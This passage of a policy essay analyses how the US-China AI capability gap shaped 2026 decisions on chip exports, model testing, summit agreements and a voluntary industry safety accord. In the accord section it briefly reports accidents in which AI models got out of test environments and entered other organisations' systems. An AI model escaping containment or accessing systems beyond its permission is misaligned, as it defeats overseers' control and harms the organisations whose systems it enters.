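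Two months earlier, officials in Washington had instead been worried that the American lead was shrinking. Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead seemed to have fallen from months to weeks after Moonshot and Alibaba announced new models in July. Officials and analysts were unsure how tightly to control access to American models and whether to restrict Chinese ones in the United States. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

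Qian thinks Washington believes China is catching up, whatever the benchmarks show, partly because of a lingering "DeepSeek shock" from January 2025. Qian also finds several of China's supposed advantages weak. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, despite frequent claims that Chinese researchers are going home. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it.

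Beliefs about the AI lead that don't depend on benchmarks won't change much when benchmark results do, so a wider measured lead may not calm Washington. A government that doesn't rely on benchmarks can also cite whichever size of gap suits its argument. Trump cited a wide lead as a reason not to open up to China, and he had long argued that regulation would help China take the lead.

Chinese statements were just as mixed. According to The Korea Times, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September that hostile forces could use AI against China, and named Claude and GPT as examples of models that make it easier to find and exploit security flaws. A month later, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) publicised the 3% figure as the lowest on record. Neither article reports how large Xi Jinping thinks the gap is.

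### Reactions to new models

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls the release of DeepSeek's R1 a "forcing event" because it exposed progress that most Americans had missed. The release did not change the balance between the two countries overnight. The planned part of Washington's response was slow and sensible. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI to test Chinese models, and CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek later that year.

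Policy on chips was much less steady. In April 2025 the US government began requiring Nvidia to have a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to satisfy earlier controls. In July it promised to grant licences, and in December Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that by November 2026 he wanted China to get only "older chips" and said he could accept selling none.

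The shock of R1 might explain the ban of April 2025, but the gap can't easily explain why the government lifted the ban three months later. JPMorganChase points to two other causes of the softer policy. The United States depends on Chinese minerals, so it was reluctant to provoke retaliation, and AI companies argued that lost sales would slow their own research. Trump's cabinet was also divided, as the commerce secretary favoured selling chips and the treasury secretary was more hostile to China. The reversals made American policy hard to predict, but they had more to do with trade and lobbying than with test scores.

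Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within days, before the model was available for download, American and British testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found it significantly weaker than the best models at hacking tasks. CAISI (2026) also assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as probably the best open-weight model at its release but behind the leading American models. The officials responded quickly to an apparently narrow gap without skipping checks, since their response was an additional check.

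China had its own surprise in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. JPMorganChase reports that some people in China called it a "reverse DeepSeek" because it suddenly made the American lead look wider. If a wide lead alarms the trailing state, China should have made some hurried decision in response, but none is easy to identify. China was already pursuing self-reliance in chips under its latest five-year plan, and had been aiming since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. Chen's warning came five months after Mythos and concerned deepfakes and data leaks as well as American hacking. But the Chinese government makes most such decisions in secret, so the absence of visible panic is only modest evidence that it did not panic.

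### Accusations and agreements

In an advisory on 8 September, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation. Beijing answered that distillation was common in the industry and accused the United States of wanting a monopoly. The LiveBench gap was shrinking at the time, and officials may have thought copying was the reason. But Anthropic had been publishing evidence of such campaigns since February, and in September it disclosed one in which Alibaba had collected 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. The agencies had a direct reason to act, whatever the size of the gap.

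Despite the quarrel, Xi visited Washington later that month. He and Trump agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that American officials had announced plans for the channel before the leaders met. Nothing suggests that either side improvised it in response to a test score. The channel was still unfinished in mid-November, when neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

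China's next major move came on 16 October, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covered the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempted technology that was already public. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Publishing a draft first is a slow way to make a rule, and it gives rivals warning. The proposal also suggests that Beijing thinks it has AI technology worth protecting, which is more consistent with feeling close to the United States in AI than with feeling desperate.

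A month later, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Anthropic had asked months earlier for the remote-access loophole to be closed, so the idea did not depend on any measurement made that autumn.

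Three days after the new rules, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the fuller wording, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Chinese state media reported Xi's more general call to keep AI under human control.

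This was a partial reversal for Trump, who had refused to slow down in September but now said that the technology might be "too super". KJZZ notes that he was under pressure from a run of technology outages, after which he replaced the White House's cyber director. His enthusiasm for guardrails was not predictable, although the talks themselves had been scheduled weeks earlier. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) summarises a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models before release.

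Jeffrey Ding had warned that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China. In this case cooperation continued for at least three days after new controls, though the two governments have published no details of the guardrails and may never agree on any. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the two armed forces also held crisis-communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November and maritime safety talks in Shanghai in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to draw up a plan for "strategic stability". Regular meetings like these probably do more for predictability than a change of a few points on LiveBench.

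### Caution at the smallest gap

Events in September 2026 suggest that a narrow gap does not necessarily prevent caution. Amodei called for a slowdown that month, when DeepSeek's new model was about to bring Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap to a record low. OpenAI also dropped its opposition to safety bills in California, and on 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI).

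The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists what companies that build frontier models should have under the accord:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including any unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
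- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the rest and makes sure problems are fixed.

The immediate cause was a series of accidents disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which their models got out of test environments and, in some cases, entered other organisations' systems. These accidents explain the accord's language about hacking much better than the gap with China does.

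The accord requires very little of the companies. It is voluntary, sets no penalties, and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the companies already had all four layers and had publicly demanded stricter rules earlier in September. It suggests that they hope to turn their own practices into law, which would burden smaller competitors. Gan's model gives another reason to expect little, since the accord does not limit speed.

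The timing is also a weaker test than it looks. Bloomberg Intelligence published the 3% figure in early October, so the latest figure available to those who signed the accord on 29 September was 6%. Trump thought the lead was at least a year, so his willingness to host the ceremony is little evidence of how a president who thought it was a few weeks would behave.

The episode is evidence against the claim that a close race makes all caution impossible. Companies asked for regulation and governments opened talks while every estimate that measured the gap in months put China less than a year behind. Nobody accepted caution that required sacrifice, such as a limit on training. But Trump refused it while believing the United States had a wide lead, so the narrow gap can't be the whole explanation.

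A lead of only six months may also be a weaker reason to keep racing than it appears. The ChinaTalk article estimates that Chinese models would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American ones. If American companies held each new model back for six months of testing, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy for about that long, and the true gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead more, but probably wouldn't eliminate it. These estimates are rough because nobody knows exactly how much China gains from copying.

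### Whether ambiguity is the main danger

Sarah Kreps would worry more about disagreement over the size of the gap than about the size itself. In her chapter of the collection she and her colleagues wrote, she argues that rivals are most likely to blunder into a crisis during the long period of uncertainty before AGI, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone".

Kreps thinks AI makes the security dilemma worse because rivals can't easily see each other's progress. Governments can count missiles by satellite, but AI progress is hidden in code, data and private data centres. Most of the work is also done by companies whose aims differ from their governments'. The longer this situation lasts, the more chances for a mistake, so she would rather reach AGI quickly, with enough openness for each side to follow the other's progress.

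She suggests that governments could track published test results, the computing power in use and the electricity that data centres consume, without requiring full disclosure. Once AGI exists, she thinks it could reduce misunderstandings further by simulating crises. A simulation might show a president how Beijing would interpret a blockade, or what sanctions would do to third countries. Rival governments could keep their own systems but agree on common assumptions and formats so that they could compare forecasts.

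Kreps acknowledges that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up while its rival stays secret, and that leaders might trust a simulation that repeats their own mistakes. She adds that slower, fragmented development could produce a patchwork of secret systems that fall just short of AGI and fail unpredictably.

Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger. He says companies once held some finished models back for many months, whereas outside testers now often get a few days to a few weeks. He thinks this change is partly due to competition, as well as to better testing methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax safeguards if competitors do so. Kreps's remedy would add to the competitive pressure, which the collection's editors note might also discourage openness.

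Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that verification is harder than Kreps's list of indicators suggests, because a government would need to look deep into a rival's economic and military secrets to tell a civilian AI system from a military one. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce visible differences between the two, such as watermarks or separate hardware. A rival might then be able to tell what a system is for, but not how capable it is.

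The past two years support Kreps's account of the problem more than her solution. R1, Mythos and Kimi K3 each caught people by surprise, and even specialists disagreed about what the new models meant. That disagreement did not shrink even though AI advanced very quickly. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. That now looks far too long, so the ambiguous period may be shorter than she feared even if no one chooses to race faster. Clear information also has risks, as the end of Khrushchev's missile bluff showed.

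None of the three surprises led to a military crisis, which is reassuring, but all of them concerned models that neither government thought could win a war. China, which is behind, is also less certain about the size of the gap than the United States is. Chinese labs tend to release their best work quickly, and the US government can download their open-weight models and test them for as long as it likes. The Chinese government can't do the same with models that American companies keep to themselves.
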